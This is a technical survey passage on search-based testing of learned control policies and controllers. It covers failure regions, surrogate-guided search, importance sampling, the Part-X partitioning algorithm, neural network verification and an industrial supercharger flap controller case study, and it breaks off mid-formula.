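# Search-based testing of learned control policies for high-risk input regions

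## Learned policies, test configurations and high-risk regions

Search-based testing treats finding the conditions under which a system fails as an optimisation problem. A program proposes a test, runs it, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next test. The method was first used in ordinary software testing, and researchers now apply it to learned control policies, which are controllers whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules. These policies park cars, drive on simulated roads or keep a walking robot upright. A good policy succeeds from almost all starting conditions, and its failures may be confined to a small region that random tests rarely reach. The search is meant to find that region in fewer runs.

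### Policy, environment and episode

A policy is a function that maps a controller's observations to its next action. Most published work in this area tests neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the network to collect more reward over time.

A policy and its environment form a loop. In the notation of *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy π receives an observation *o*ₜ at step *t* and returns an action *a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ), and the environment returns a reward *r*ₜ. The loop stops when the task succeeds, a failure occurs or time runs out. Each run of the loop is an episode.

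The unit of testing is the whole episode, because a run can fail even when each action looks acceptable. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states. From either state, the policy can go straight to the goal or cross to the other state. If crossing has zero cost, it is a harmless first move, since the goal is still one step away afterwards. A policy that always crosses therefore makes an acceptable choice at every step but never reaches the goal. Checking its actions one by one would miss this failure, while running it to the time limit reveals it. However, a failed episode doesn't show which decision caused the failure, and the paper leaves locating that decision to future work.

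### The parking task as a running example

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) use a simulated car park with 20 slots. The policy controls one car's throttle and steering and must park it in a target slot, facing the right way, without hitting the cars parked in other slots. During training, the policy receives a penalty at every step in proportion to the car's distance from the target, a bonus for arriving and a large penalty for a collision. An episode ends when the car parks correctly, collides or runs out of time. Testers count collisions and timeouts as failures.

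Tests differ in their configuration, the list of numbers that specifies a test before it starts. For the parking task, the list has 24 entries. One gives the target slot, from 1 to 20. Another gives the car's initial heading as a fraction of a full turn, from 0.0 up to but not including 1.0. Twenty entries are zeros and ones that mark which slots hold a parked car, and the last two are the car's starting coordinates, *x* between −10 and 10 and *y* between −5 and 5. The set of all valid lists is the configuration space, which has one dimension for each of the 24 numbers. The target and parked cars alone allow about 10.5 million combinations, because there are 20 possible targets and each of the other 19 slots can be full or empty.

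Test configurations for other tasks are also lists of numbers. Biagiola and Tonella use 47 numbers to describe the initial joint positions and velocities of a walking robot. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) tests a driving policy on configurations of 66 numbers, which cover the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

A configuration fixes how an episode starts, but in the walking-robot and driving simulators the same configuration can give different results from run to run. Biagiola and Tonella therefore ran each configuration ten times in these simulators and counted a failure only when more than half of the runs failed.

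Changing the configuration also differs from tampering with the sensors. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Gimitest* with a policy that lands a spaceship. A search over configurations might start the ship unusually high or short of fuel, while an adversarial test gives the policy a false altitude so that the engines fire too late.

### Why an impossible test is not a fair one

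Some 24-number configurations describe a task that no driver could complete. If a parked car already fills the target slot, every policy fails, and the tester learns nothing about the one under test. Biagiola and Tonella therefore impose validity constraints that a configuration must satisfy before the tester runs it. The target slot must be empty, and all slot numbers must lie between 1 and 20. The limit on *x* keeps the car from starting too far away, and the limit on *y* keeps it from starting too close to parked cars to manoeuvre.

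Rules that exclude impossible configurations matter more in search-based testing than in random testing. The policy fails in these configurations every time, so they get the highest score, and an unconstrained search will move towards them.

For the parking task, a developer can write rules that exclude infeasible configurations in a few lines, but this is hardly practical for a driving scenario with 66 numbers. Kang and colleagues warn that without such rules, infeasible configurations inflate the measured crash rate. They therefore count a failure only if a second, separately trained policy completes the same task. This count is conservative because it excludes any configuration where both policies fail, even if a better driver would have succeeded. The second driving policy itself failed in 2.5 percent of random tests. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors* (2025) describes a similar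 check that uses a search-based planner instead of a second policy. The planner tries to solve each generated task independently, which separates the policy's errors from tasks that have no solution.

Steinmetz and colleagues state the principle behind both checks, which is that a starting state counts as a bug in a policy only if some other policy would do better from it. They also show that testers settle for approximations because deciding whether a better policy exists includes, in general, the problem of finding the best possible plan, and people train policies largely for tasks where planning is too hard.

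### One failure, the worst failure, or the region where failures cluster

A tester may want any single failure, the most severe failure, or a map of where failures concentrate. Papers often call all three "finding failures", but the answers can be very different. Suppose a tester runs five configurations of the parking task, then runs 100 variations of each, with the same target and parked cars but a slightly different starting position and heading. The numbers in the table are invented.

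| Configuration | Target slot | Parked cars | Start (*x*, *y*) | Heading | Result | Impact speed | Failures in 100 nearby runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3, 5 | (−2.0, 1.0) | 0.10 | collision | 0.6 m/s | 3 |
| B | 20 | 19 | (9.5, −4.8) | 0.50 | collision | 4.1 m/s | 1 |
| C | 11 | 10, 12 | (3.0, 4.5) | 0.75 | collision | 1.2 m/s | 62 |
| D | 11 | 10, 12 | (3.4, 4.4) | 0.74 | parked | – | 58 |
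| E | 7 | none | (0.0, 0.0) | 0.00 | parked | – | 0 |

A tester who only needs proof that the policy can fail may stop at A. This is falsification, the search for an input that makes a system violate a stated requirement. A tester who wants the crash with the hardest impact will pick B, although almost every small change to B prevents the crash. The failures cluster around C, where the impact is mild but well over half of the neighbouring starts end in a collision. This neighbourhood is a high-risk region, a part of the configuration space where failures are much more frequent or more severe than elsewhere. D is also in this region but happened to pass, so a tester who ran only D would have marked the area as safe.

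A method built for one of these aims can do badly at another. Falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe or the most likely one, and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) point out in *The Pursuit of Diversity* that more failures are not necessarily distinct failures. For example, fifty failures could all be slightly shifted copies of C.

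Mapping is the most demanding of the three aims. In the table, learning that C matters more than A took 100 extra runs per row. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, note that in general nobody can compute the full set of failing inputs. They approximated it by running tests spread evenly over the whole space, which was feasible in their valet-parking study because each configuration has three numbers. With 24 numbers, an even grid would take far too many runs.

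The table does not record how often a car would really start from each position. A high-risk region that fills one percent of the configuration space could contain half of the starts that occur in daily use, or none of them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers two further tasks that depend on knowing these frequencies, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability that any failure occurs. Both matter for deciding whether to deploy a system.

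Formal verification aims to prove that a policy satisfies a written specification, which is a stronger goal than any of these methods has. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes falsification among the methods with weaker guarantees, because a search that finds no failure does not show that none exists.

### The search loop

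The tutorial *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021) describes search-based test generation as automated guess-and-check. The loop proposes a configuration, runs the episode, scores it, and uses the score to choose the next configuration.

The score comes from the objective function, which many papers call a fitness function. It is a different thing from the oracle, which decides whether a test passed or failed. The valet-parking study shows both at work. In the simulation a pedestrian crosses in front of a car that is parking itself. The configuration consists of the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment at which the pedestrian starts to walk. Sorokin and colleagues calculate two scores from each run: the distance between car and pedestrian, with an adjustment for whether the pedestrian is in front of the car, and the car's speed at the closest point. The oracle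 then compares these two numbers with thresholds from the safety requirement and returns a verdict. (Where no written requirement exists, the verdict has to come from somewhere else, such as a comparison with another policy.)

A graded score matters because it can guide a search towards configurations that come close to failing. If 99 configurations in 100 pass, a pass/fail score rates all 99 the same. For the parking task, Biagiola and Tonella tried episode length as a graded score, reasoning that a policy that takes long to park is struggling. They used it for a policy trained without parked cars. With cars in the neighbouring slots, the score could mislead, because a quick collision ends the episode early and would look like an easy case. The objective function also need not match the training reward. Steinmetz and colleagues give the example of a driving policy that learned to save travel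 time as well as avoid crashes; a tester may reasonably score only the crashes.

Hill climbing is the simplest search. In the version of Biagiola and Tonella it goes like this:

1. Start from one configuration, either a random one or one in which the policy failed during training.
2. Make a batch of neighbours, each with a small random change, for instance a new heading or one more parked car. Reject any change that breaks a validity constraint.
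3. Score the neighbours and move to the best one if it beats the current configuration.
4. Repeat until nothing improves or time runs out.

Old failures make useful starting points for a search even after the policy has learned to handle them. In a hypothetical example from Biagiola and Tonella, the policy now succeeds from a start where it failed during training, but may fail again if the car is turned to face away from the target slot. However, hill climbing compares only nearby configurations, so a climb towards higher impact speed that began at A in the table could stop at the worst crash near A, far from B.

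A genetic algorithm works on a population of configurations. In each round, it scores them all and carries the best over unchanged to the next round. It fills the remaining places by combining pairs of high-scoring parents (crossover) and making small random changes to the offspring (mutation). Biagiola and Tonella also occasionally replace the worst members with old failures or random configurations to keep the population from stagnating.

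In the parking task, crossover cuts two parents' parameter lists at the same point and swaps the tails. For example, one parent might have target slot 20, heading 0.0, parked cars in slots 3 and 8, and a start at (0, 0), while the other has target slot 15, heading 0.5, parked cars in slots 1 and 9, and a start at (−1, 2.5). If the cut comes after the target slot, one child has target slot 20 and everything else from the second parent, and the other has target slot 15 and everything else from the first. If the first parent had a car in slot 15, that car would block the second child's target, and the algorithm would discard the swap.

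### Where the surrogate model comes in

Both searches need many scores, and each score requires a simulation. Xu and colleagues say a single run can take up to tens of seconds. In their experiments, a search could require as many as 5,000 scores to choose one test configuration, which would take more than a day at 20 seconds per simulation.

A surrogate model replaces most simulator runs. It is a learned model that predicts the result of a test from the configuration and takes little compute to run. Biagiola and Tonella train theirs on the log that reinforcement learning already produces, which records thousands of configurations and whether the policy failed in each. The search repeatedly proposes configurations and uses the surrogate's failure prediction, a number between 0 and 1, as its objective function. Only the configuration with the highest prediction goes to the simulator, where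 the policy runs and the oracle determines whether it fails. Because the surrogate is a neural network, its gradient can also guide mutation by showing which of the 24 numbers affects the prediction most and in which direction to change it.

The surrogate's prediction is only an approximation. Biagiola and Tonella explain that the log may be too small or too uniform. Some recorded failures also happen by chance, because a policy in training takes some actions at random in order to explore. They argue that the search can tolerate these errors because it needs only a direction, not a perfect forecast. When the surrogate predicts a failure that does not happen, the tester wastes one simulation but discovers the error. The tester has no way to notice the opposite error, because a failing configuration that gets a low score is never simulated.

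## Mathematical results on sampling, search and partitioning

Random testing does not have this blind spot, because it can draw any configuration regardless of a surrogate's predictions. But when failures are rare, it needs very many runs to find even one.

### The cost of random testing

Suppose a tester draws *N* configurations independently from the distribution encountered in use, and each test fails with probability *p*. All *N* tests then pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is very close to exp(−*pN*) for small *p*.

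Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the figures for a policy that keeps a simulated humanoid robot standing. It fails about once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. If a tester runs 300,000 random episodes, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − 1/110,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ exp(−2.73) ≈ 0.065.

Even a test campaign longer than all of training has a 6.5 percent chance of missing the problem. With 10,000 episodes, the chance is 91 percent.

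For a 95 percent chance of at least one failure, the tester needs about 3/*p* runs, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. That is roughly 330,000 episodes for the humanoid. With 2/*p* runs, the chance of missing every failure is still 13.5 percent. (An appendix to the paper puts it above 50 percent, which does not follow from the formula.)

Cars require far more testing. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that decides one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the 3/*p* rule, the company would need about 300 million crash-free miles to be 95 percent confident of that.

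Testing on a systematic grid is also impractical when the space has many dimensions. With *k* values in each of *d* dimensions, a grid has *k*ᵈ cells. Ten values per dimension give 1,000 cells for the three-number valet-parking configurations, but a trillion for the driving task of Uesato and colleagues, where 12 numbers describe the shape of the track. At one run per second, a trillion runs would take about 32,000 years. For the driving configurations with 66 numbers, even two values per dimension give 7 × 10¹⁹ cells. The formula for random testing does not contain *d*; random testing is slow because failures are rare, however many dimensions the space has.

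### Finding one failure and estimating the failure rate

To do better than random testing, a tester needs some knowledge of where the failures are. Uesato and colleagues express this knowledge as a function *f*(*x*), the probability that an episode starting from configuration *x* fails. This probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because the simulator and the policy may both behave randomly.

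Suppose first that the tester knows the failure probability *f* of every configuration exactly and wants to find a single failure in as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to repeat the configuration with the highest *f*. The expected number of tests is then 1/max *f*, and no strategy can do better because no test fails with a probability above max *f*. Although optimal for falsification, this strategy is useless for mapping because it tests only one point.

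In practice the tester has only a learned estimate of *f*, and its highest peak may be an error. Uesato and colleagues therefore draw a batch of random configurations, run the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and start again with a new batch if it passes. (How they train the predictor, and how many runs it saves, belongs with the simulator experiments below.)

Estimating the overall failure rate *p* calls for a different choice of tests. The standard tool is importance sampling. Let *u*(*x*) be the natural density, which describes how often each configuration occurs in use. The tester draws from another density *q*(*x*) that favours dangerous configurations, and then corrects for the distortion by counting each failure with weight *u*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). If the tester draws a configuration ten times too often, each failure there counts for a tenth. The average weighted result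 is

∫ *q*(*x*) · [*u*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *f*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ *u*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x* = *p*.

The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. The cancellation requires *q* to be above zero wherever a failure can occur.

Many densities meet this condition, but some give much noisier estimates than others. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate's variance is lowest when *q* is proportional to √*f*(*x*) · *u*(*x*). The variance of one weighted result is ∫ *u*²*f*/*q* d*x* − *p*², and only the integral depends on *q*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral is never smaller than (∫ *u*√*f* d*x*)², and it reaches this value when *q* is proportional to *u*√*f*.

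The square root appears because a test with a small failure probability *f* has a standard deviation of about √*f*. More tests should go where results vary more, which favors failure-prone configurations less strongly than allocating tests in proportion to *f*. In a deterministic simulator, *f* is always 0 or 1, so taking the square root changes nothing, and sampling from the ideal density produces only failing configurations.

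Suppose, for example, that 99 percent of the configurations that occur in use fail with probability 10⁻⁶ and the other 1 percent fail with probability 10⁻². The overall failure rate is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and the small region accounts for 99 percent of it. The optimal shares of tests for the large and small regions are in the ratio 0.99 × √10⁻⁶ = 0.00099 to 0.01 × √10⁻² = 0.00100, so about half the tests should go to the small region. Each failure in the small region is then weighted by 0.02, and each failure in the large region by 1.99.

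| Allocation of tests | Share in small region | Average tests until first failure | Tests for a standard error of 10% of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural density *u* | 1% | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| *u* × √*f* | 50% | 199 | 39,000 |
| *u* × *f* | 99% | 101 | 990,000 |
| Small region only | 100% | 100 | not possible |

The third row is surprising because sampling in proportion to *f* itself finds a first failure almost as fast as possible, yet estimates the failure rate no better than random testing. Few tests reach the large region, so each failure there must be weighted about a hundredfold, and a single one distorts the estimate. In the last row, the tester learns nothing about the large region. If that region's failure probability were 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶, it would produce about half of all failures, but the test results would look the same.

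Uesato and colleagues use rejection sampling to draw from the optimal density. They draw a configuration from the natural density, keep it with probability √*f*, and otherwise discard it and draw again. They simulate only the configurations they keep, so the discarded ones take almost no compute.

With a learned estimate in place of the true *f*, the result stays unbiased as long as the predictions stay above zero, but almost every individual campaign can still be far off. Suppose that in the two-region example the large region contains a pocket with 0.1 percent of all configurations, where a tenth of episodes fail, and the predictor rates the pocket as safe as its surroundings. The true failure rate is now about 2 × 10⁻⁴. In 95 percent of 1,000-test campaigns, no failure from the pocket turns up, and the estimate centres on half the true rate. In the other 5 percent, it comes out about ten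 times too high.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate based on few samples will often be too low when the predictor underestimates the failure risk of some configurations. They expect their predictor to mostly overestimate the risk, because it learns from weaker versions of the policy. As a safeguard, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone.

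### Part-X: dividing the space into safe, unsafe and undecided boxes

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm of the same name that divides the configuration space into boxes and labels each one as satisfying the requirement, violating it or undecided. Engineers can use these labels to locate failures, which they cannot do from a failure rate alone.

Part-X assumes a deterministic system in which every run produces a score. The score is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. A later section explains how to derive such scores from temporal logic requirements. The main example is a simulated F-16 with an automatic ground-avoidance system. A configuration consists of the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw angles, and the score is the lowest altitude during the next 15 seconds. The controller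 is conventional rather than learned, but Part-X uses only its inputs and outputs.

Part-X uses Gaussian processes to predict scores between tests. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that fits a smooth surface through known results. For each untested configuration, it gives a best guess, based mainly on nearby tests, and a standard deviation, which estimates how far off the guess may be. The standard deviation is zero at a tested configuration and grows with distance from it. As an invented example, if two runs with similar roll angles reached minimum altitudes of 40 and 50 feet, the prediction halfway between them might be 45 feet, give or take 5. Far from any test, it might be 45 feet, give or take 60, so a crash would be quite possible.

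A single Gaussian process for the whole space would assume that the score varies at the same rate everywhere. That is a poor assumption for a system whose behaviour can change abruptly, so Part-X fits a separate, local one in each box. It proceeds as follows:

1. Treat the whole configuration space as one undecided box.
2. In each undecided box, spread some initial tests evenly (30 in the F-16 study) and fit a Gaussian process. Then add more tests one at a time (10 in the study), each where the model sees the best prospect of a score lower than any found so far in the box.
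3. At many random points in the box, calculate a lower and an upper limit for the predicted score. If even the lowest limit is above zero, label the box satisfying. If even the highest limit is below zero, label it violating. Otherwise leave it undecided.
4. Cut each undecided box into equal parts, two in the study, along a randomly chosen dimension. Stop cutting along a dimension when the box's side is down to a set fraction of the original length, here a thousandth.
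5. Spend some further tests on boxes that already have a label, with more going to those where the model gives a higher chance of violation. If the new results no longer support a label, return the box to undecided.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out or no box is left to split.

Because Part-X splits only undecided boxes, the tests gather along the border between safe and unsafe configurations. (The supercharger study in the next section builds its partitions with a regression tree instead.)

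The last output is the violating volume, the share of the configuration space that breaks the requirement. Adding up the boxes gives a crude estimate because many boxes on the border stay undecided. On the Goldstein–Price function, a standard two-dimensional test problem, the violating and undecided boxes together covered an area of 1.18, while random sampling gave an estimate of 0.30 for the true violating area. Pedrielli and colleagues got 0.304 by using the Gaussian processes inside the boxes and counting only the points where the predicted score, with an allowance for uncertainty, fell below zero.

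The F-16 experiments varied the starting altitude, and each was repeated 50 times with 5,000 runs per repetition. The table compares Part-X with uniform random testing.

| Starting altitude (ft) | Repetitions with a failure, Part-X | Repetitions with a failure, random | Violating volume, Part-X estimate | Lowest score, Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.45 |
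| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 |

At 2,300 feet, failures are common enough that random testing does as well as Part-X, and its volume estimate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ nearly matches Part-X's. Part-X is more useful at 2,338 feet and just above, where violations are very rare, although at 2,338.4 feet it found none of them in 46 of 50 repetitions. At 2,338.5 feet it found no violation but still estimated a small violating volume. The 95 percent interval for that estimate runs from zero to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶, so the data are compatible with either a few failing configurations or none.

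Pedrielli and colleagues also prove a bound on the volume that Part-X mislabels. The proof assumes that the system is deterministic, that the configuration space and the scores are bounded, and that the space divides into regions within which the score varies smoothly. It also assumes that the settings of each Gaussian process are known, although in practice they have to be estimated from the data. Finally, it requires the model from the initial tests to pass cross-validation, a check on how well the model predicts results held back from it.

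The bound itself can be weak. The probability that the mislabelled volume stays within a chosen tolerance is at least a product of factors (1 − δ), one for each newly labelled or relabelled box. For a box with *n* tests,

δ = [ln(1/*a*) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln *n* + 1] / *n*,

where α is a chosen error level and *a* is a probability from the box's Gaussian process. With *n* = 40, α = 0.05 and *a* = 0.5, δ is about 0.30. Ten such boxes bring the guaranteed probability down to about 3 percent. The labels may be far more reliable than that, as the volume estimates suggest, but the theorem doesn't show it until each box has many more tests.

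Pedrielli and colleagues leave random systems and higher dimensions to future work. Their results therefore don't cover the walking-robot and driving simulators, where the same configuration can pass on one run and fail on another. The limit on dimensions matters for a task like parking, because halving each of its 24 dimensions once would produce almost 17 million boxes, each needing its own tests.

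### Enumerating the unsafe inputs of a network

A tester who has the policy's network, and not only a simulator, can replace these predictions with proofs. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe the task as taking a network, a set of possible inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and computing every input in the set that leads to an unsafe output. For a navigation robot, the inputs might be all sensor readings consistent with an obstacle straight ahead, and the unsafe output would be the command to drive forward.

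*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents an exact method that splits boxes much as Part-X does. It uses a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network, to check whether each box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If a box contains both, the method cuts it in half and checks each half, continuing until every box is provably all safe or all unsafe. In a small example with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, it found that exactly 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs were unsafe.

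Counting unsafe inputs exactly takes a lot of computing time. Deciding whether any unsafe inputs exist is NP-complete, and Marzari and colleagues prove that counting all of them is #P-complete, a class of counting problems with no known efficient general algorithm. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs, it did not finish in 24 hours.

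Approximate methods scale much better. The same paper presents a randomised method that bounds the unsafe share with at least 99 percent confidence. For a ten-input network, it returned a range of 74.3 to 77.2 percent after five hours. RF-ProVe, introduced in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), is faster still. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on average to find all inputs that produce a given output. RF-ProVe covered 90.5 percent of those inputs in 0.3 seconds, and only 0.06 percent of the volume it returned fell outside the correct set.

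RF-ProVe trains many small decision trees on random samples and collects the boxes in which every sample gave the output of interest. A box with few samples can look uniform by chance, so the method draws *n* new ones and keeps the box only if they all give that output. As in random testing, if less than a fraction *R* of the box gives that output, the chance that all *n* samples do is below *R*ⁿ, so *n* = ln δ / ln *R* samples keep the risk of accepting such a box below δ. For *R* = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, that is 1,379 samples. On a lunar-landing policy, this check reduced the error from 3.5 to 0.3 percent.

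All these methods check a single decision of the network, while testing a policy involves whole episodes. An unsafe input may never occur in any episode, and an episode can fail without any single action looking unsafe, as in the earlier two-state example. To cover episodes, a verifier must also account for how the environment responds to each action. According to the survey by Marzari and colleagues, this requires dynamics that are known or can be safely approximated, and a black-box simulator provides neither. Approximation errors also build up as the episode gets longer. Manganaris and colleagues add that many verification tools handle only fairly small feedforward networks, not the transformers and diffusion models used in recent robot policies.

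RF-ProVe's sampling rule would work for episodes, because it needs only a yes or no from each independent sample. But a network evaluation takes a tiny fraction of a second, whereas running 1,379 episodes for one box, at 20 seconds each, would take almost eight hours.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

Pedrielli and colleagues point out that most falsification methods yield no conclusion when the budget runs out without a failure, which keeps them out of certification procedures. The conclusions a tester can draw depend on how the tests were chosen.

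If *N* tests are independent random draws and all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/*N* with 95 percent confidence. For 300,000 passes, this limit is one failure in 100,000 episodes. The humanoid policy's failure rate of one in 110,000 is below that limit, so 300,000 passes would not prove that it never falls. The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Uniform draws from the configuration space bound the share of that space that fails, not the failure rate in daily use.

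A guided search is more likely than random testing to find a failure, but if it finds none, it supports a weaker conclusion about the overall failure rate. In the two-region example, suppose 500 tests in each region find no failures. Without trusting the predictor, the tester knows only that the large region's failure rate is probably below 3/500, or 0.6 percent. Because that region makes up nearly the whole space, the limit on the overall rate is also about 0.6 percent, whereas 1,000 random tests without a failure would have given a limit of 0.3 percent. A hill climb that stayed near its starting point gives no such limit, because its tests are not a random sample of any region, and its result applies only to that search with that starting point and budget.

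A proof by exact enumeration is much stronger within its scope. If the enumeration finds no unsafe input, no input in the chosen set makes the network choose an unsafe output. The proof does not show what happens over an episode or whether the tester defined unsafe outputs correctly.

Graded scores can provide evidence that pass/fail results do not. In the F-16 study, all 250,000 random tests passed at 2,338.4 feet, as did all 250,000 at 2,400 feet. Yet Part-X found failing configurations at 2,338.4 feet. If its estimate of their volume is right, random testing had a 43 percent chance of missing them all. The scores did distinguish the two cases, since the lowest random run cleared the ground by less than a tenth of a foot at 2,338.4 feet and by almost 62 feet at 2,400 feet. The larger margin makes a hidden failure unlikely only if the score cannot drop sharply between neighbouring tests,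 which no finite number of black-box runs can establish.

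## An industrial case study: the supercharger flap controller

How sharply a score can change between neighbouring tests depends on the system. For a controller of a small flap in a car engine, the score mostly changes smoothly. In *MiL Testing of Highly Configurable Continuous Controllers* (2014), Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues tested this controller with sensitivity analysis, partitioning and a surrogate-guided search. Engineers at Delphi Automotive Systems, a supplier of car parts, had designed it by hand as a PID controller, the standard type in industry. The test method uses only the controller's inputs and outputs, however, so much of it could also work for a learned policy.

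### The flap and its PID controller

A supercharger compresses the air supplied to the engine, which gives the car more torque at low engine speeds. A flap lets air bypass the compressor. The flap is fully open at position 0, where the air pressure is lowest, and closed at position 1, where it is highest. The controller receives a desired position and has to move the flap there.

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that such a controller adds up. They all depend on the error *e*(*t*), the desired position minus the actual position at time *t*:

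output(*t*) = *a* · *e*(*t*) + *b* · ∫ *e*(*t*) d*t* + *c* · d*e*(*t*)/d*t*

The proportional term pushes the flap harder the further it is from its target. On its own, it can leave a small permanent error, for instance if a spring pulls back with equal force. The integral term keeps growing while any error remains, so it eventually removes the error. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing and can slow the flap before it reaches the target. If the constants *a*, *b* and *c* don't suit the hardware, the flap may respond slowly, overshoot its target or keep swinging around it.

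Industrial versions have more terms and constants. This one has six calibration parameters, Cal1 to Cal6, which engineers set to match the hardware in a particular car. The complete model has 443 blocks in Simulink, a program for drawing a system as connected blocks and simulating it. The controller has 242 of these blocks, and the other 201 model the plant, meaning the flap and its surroundings.

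Car makers and their suppliers test such controllers in three stages:

- In model-in-the-loop testing, both the controller and the plant are simulation models. Engineers can change the design quickly, run many tests and break nothing.
- In software-in-the-loop testing, engineers have turned the controller model into program code, but the plant is still simulated. These tests check the code against the model, including the conversion from floating-point to fixed-point numbers.
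- In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the finished software runs on the car's electronic control unit. The plant is either a real device or a computer that imitates its signals in real time. This stage is the closest to reality, and also the slowest and most expensive.

The flap study searches for failures in the first stage, where a design error is cheapest to fix. At the time, most companies ran only a few model-in-the-loop simulations by hand, chosen from experience, so they tended to miss problems their engineers did not already suspect.

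### The earlier heatmap method

The same group had first tested the controller with its calibration fixed. *Search-Based Automated Testing of Continuous Controllers* (Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues, 2014) describes a configuration with only two numbers, an initial and a final desired position. The controller has one second to bring the flap to the initial position and another to move it to the final one. The first move is necessary because the model always starts with the flap at zero, and testing only from there would cover only increases in position.

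Each simulation produces a curve of the flap's position over time, and five objective functions turn the curve into scores. All of them look at the second move:

- **Liveness** is the largest gap between the desired and actual positions in the last 0.2 seconds.
- **Stability** is the standard deviation of the actual position in the same period, which is high if the flap keeps swinging.
- **Smoothness** is the largest gap after the flap has first come within 0.05 of its target, so it measures how far the flap overshoots or undershoots.
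- **Normalised smoothness** is this gap divided by the sum of the gap and the distance between the two desired positions. A gap of 0.05 scores 0.5 after a move of 0.05, but only 0.09 after a move of 0.5.
- **Responsiveness** is the time until the flap first comes within 0.03 of its target.

None of the scores includes a pass mark, because the tolerable overshoot and response time depend on the hardware and the customer, and nobody knows them at this stage. The search looks for the highest scores, and engineers act as the oracle by judging the resulting curves.

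The method divides the square of possible position pairs into 100 equal regions, runs at least ten tests in each, and shades each region by its average score. Random sampling needed 2,031 tests on average to put ten in every region. Adaptive random search, which prefers points far from earlier tests, needed 1,477, saving almost five hours at 31 seconds per simulation.

Engineers then choose among the darkest regions. For the flap, they concentrate on moves that start or end near the closed position, where damage is more likely. A hill climb starts from the worst test in each chosen region and tries 100 small changes, which takes about an hour. Hill climbing worked best in dark regions surrounded by other dark regions, where the score rose steadily towards the worst case. In one representative region of this kind, it found a score about 7.8 percent higher than the highest from exploration.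 In isolated dark regions, it did slightly better with occasional random restarts. Simulated annealing, a variant that sometimes accepts a lower-scoring configuration to avoid getting stuck, never beat random search.

The search produced 15 worst-case tests, and the engineers judged that nine of them broke a requirement. None of the nine had come up in manual testing. In one, the flap moved from 0.8 towards 0.3 and overshot by about 0.2 before settling.

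A heatmap of a deliberately faulty controller shows why a few manual tests can easily miss such problems. The controller was stable in more than 95 percent of the square. But in a region with initial positions between 0.8 and 0.9 and final positions below 0.1, the search found a clear violation at an initial position of 0.82 and a final position of 0.08.

This method cannot handle the calibration parameters. Dividing each of the eight dimensions into ten intervals would create 100 million regions, and running ten tests in each would take about 980 years at 31 seconds per test. The map would also have too many dimensions to draw.

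### Finding the dimensions that matter

The 2014 study searches all eight dimensions. The two positions keep their range from 0 to 1, and the calibration parameters have these ranges:

| Parameter | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Cal1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Cal2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cal3 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Cal4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cal5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Cal6 | 1 | 1.2 |

Three objective functions measure stability, smoothness and responsiveness. The stability score is now the largest gap between desired and actual position after a settling time, much like the earlier liveness score.

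To find out which of the eight numbers affect each score, Matinnejad and colleagues use the elementary effects method, a form of sensitivity analysis that the statistician Max Morris introduced in 1991. It changes one number at a time and records how much the score moves. For an objective function *F* and a configuration (*x*₁, …, *x*₈), the elementary effect of dimension *i* is

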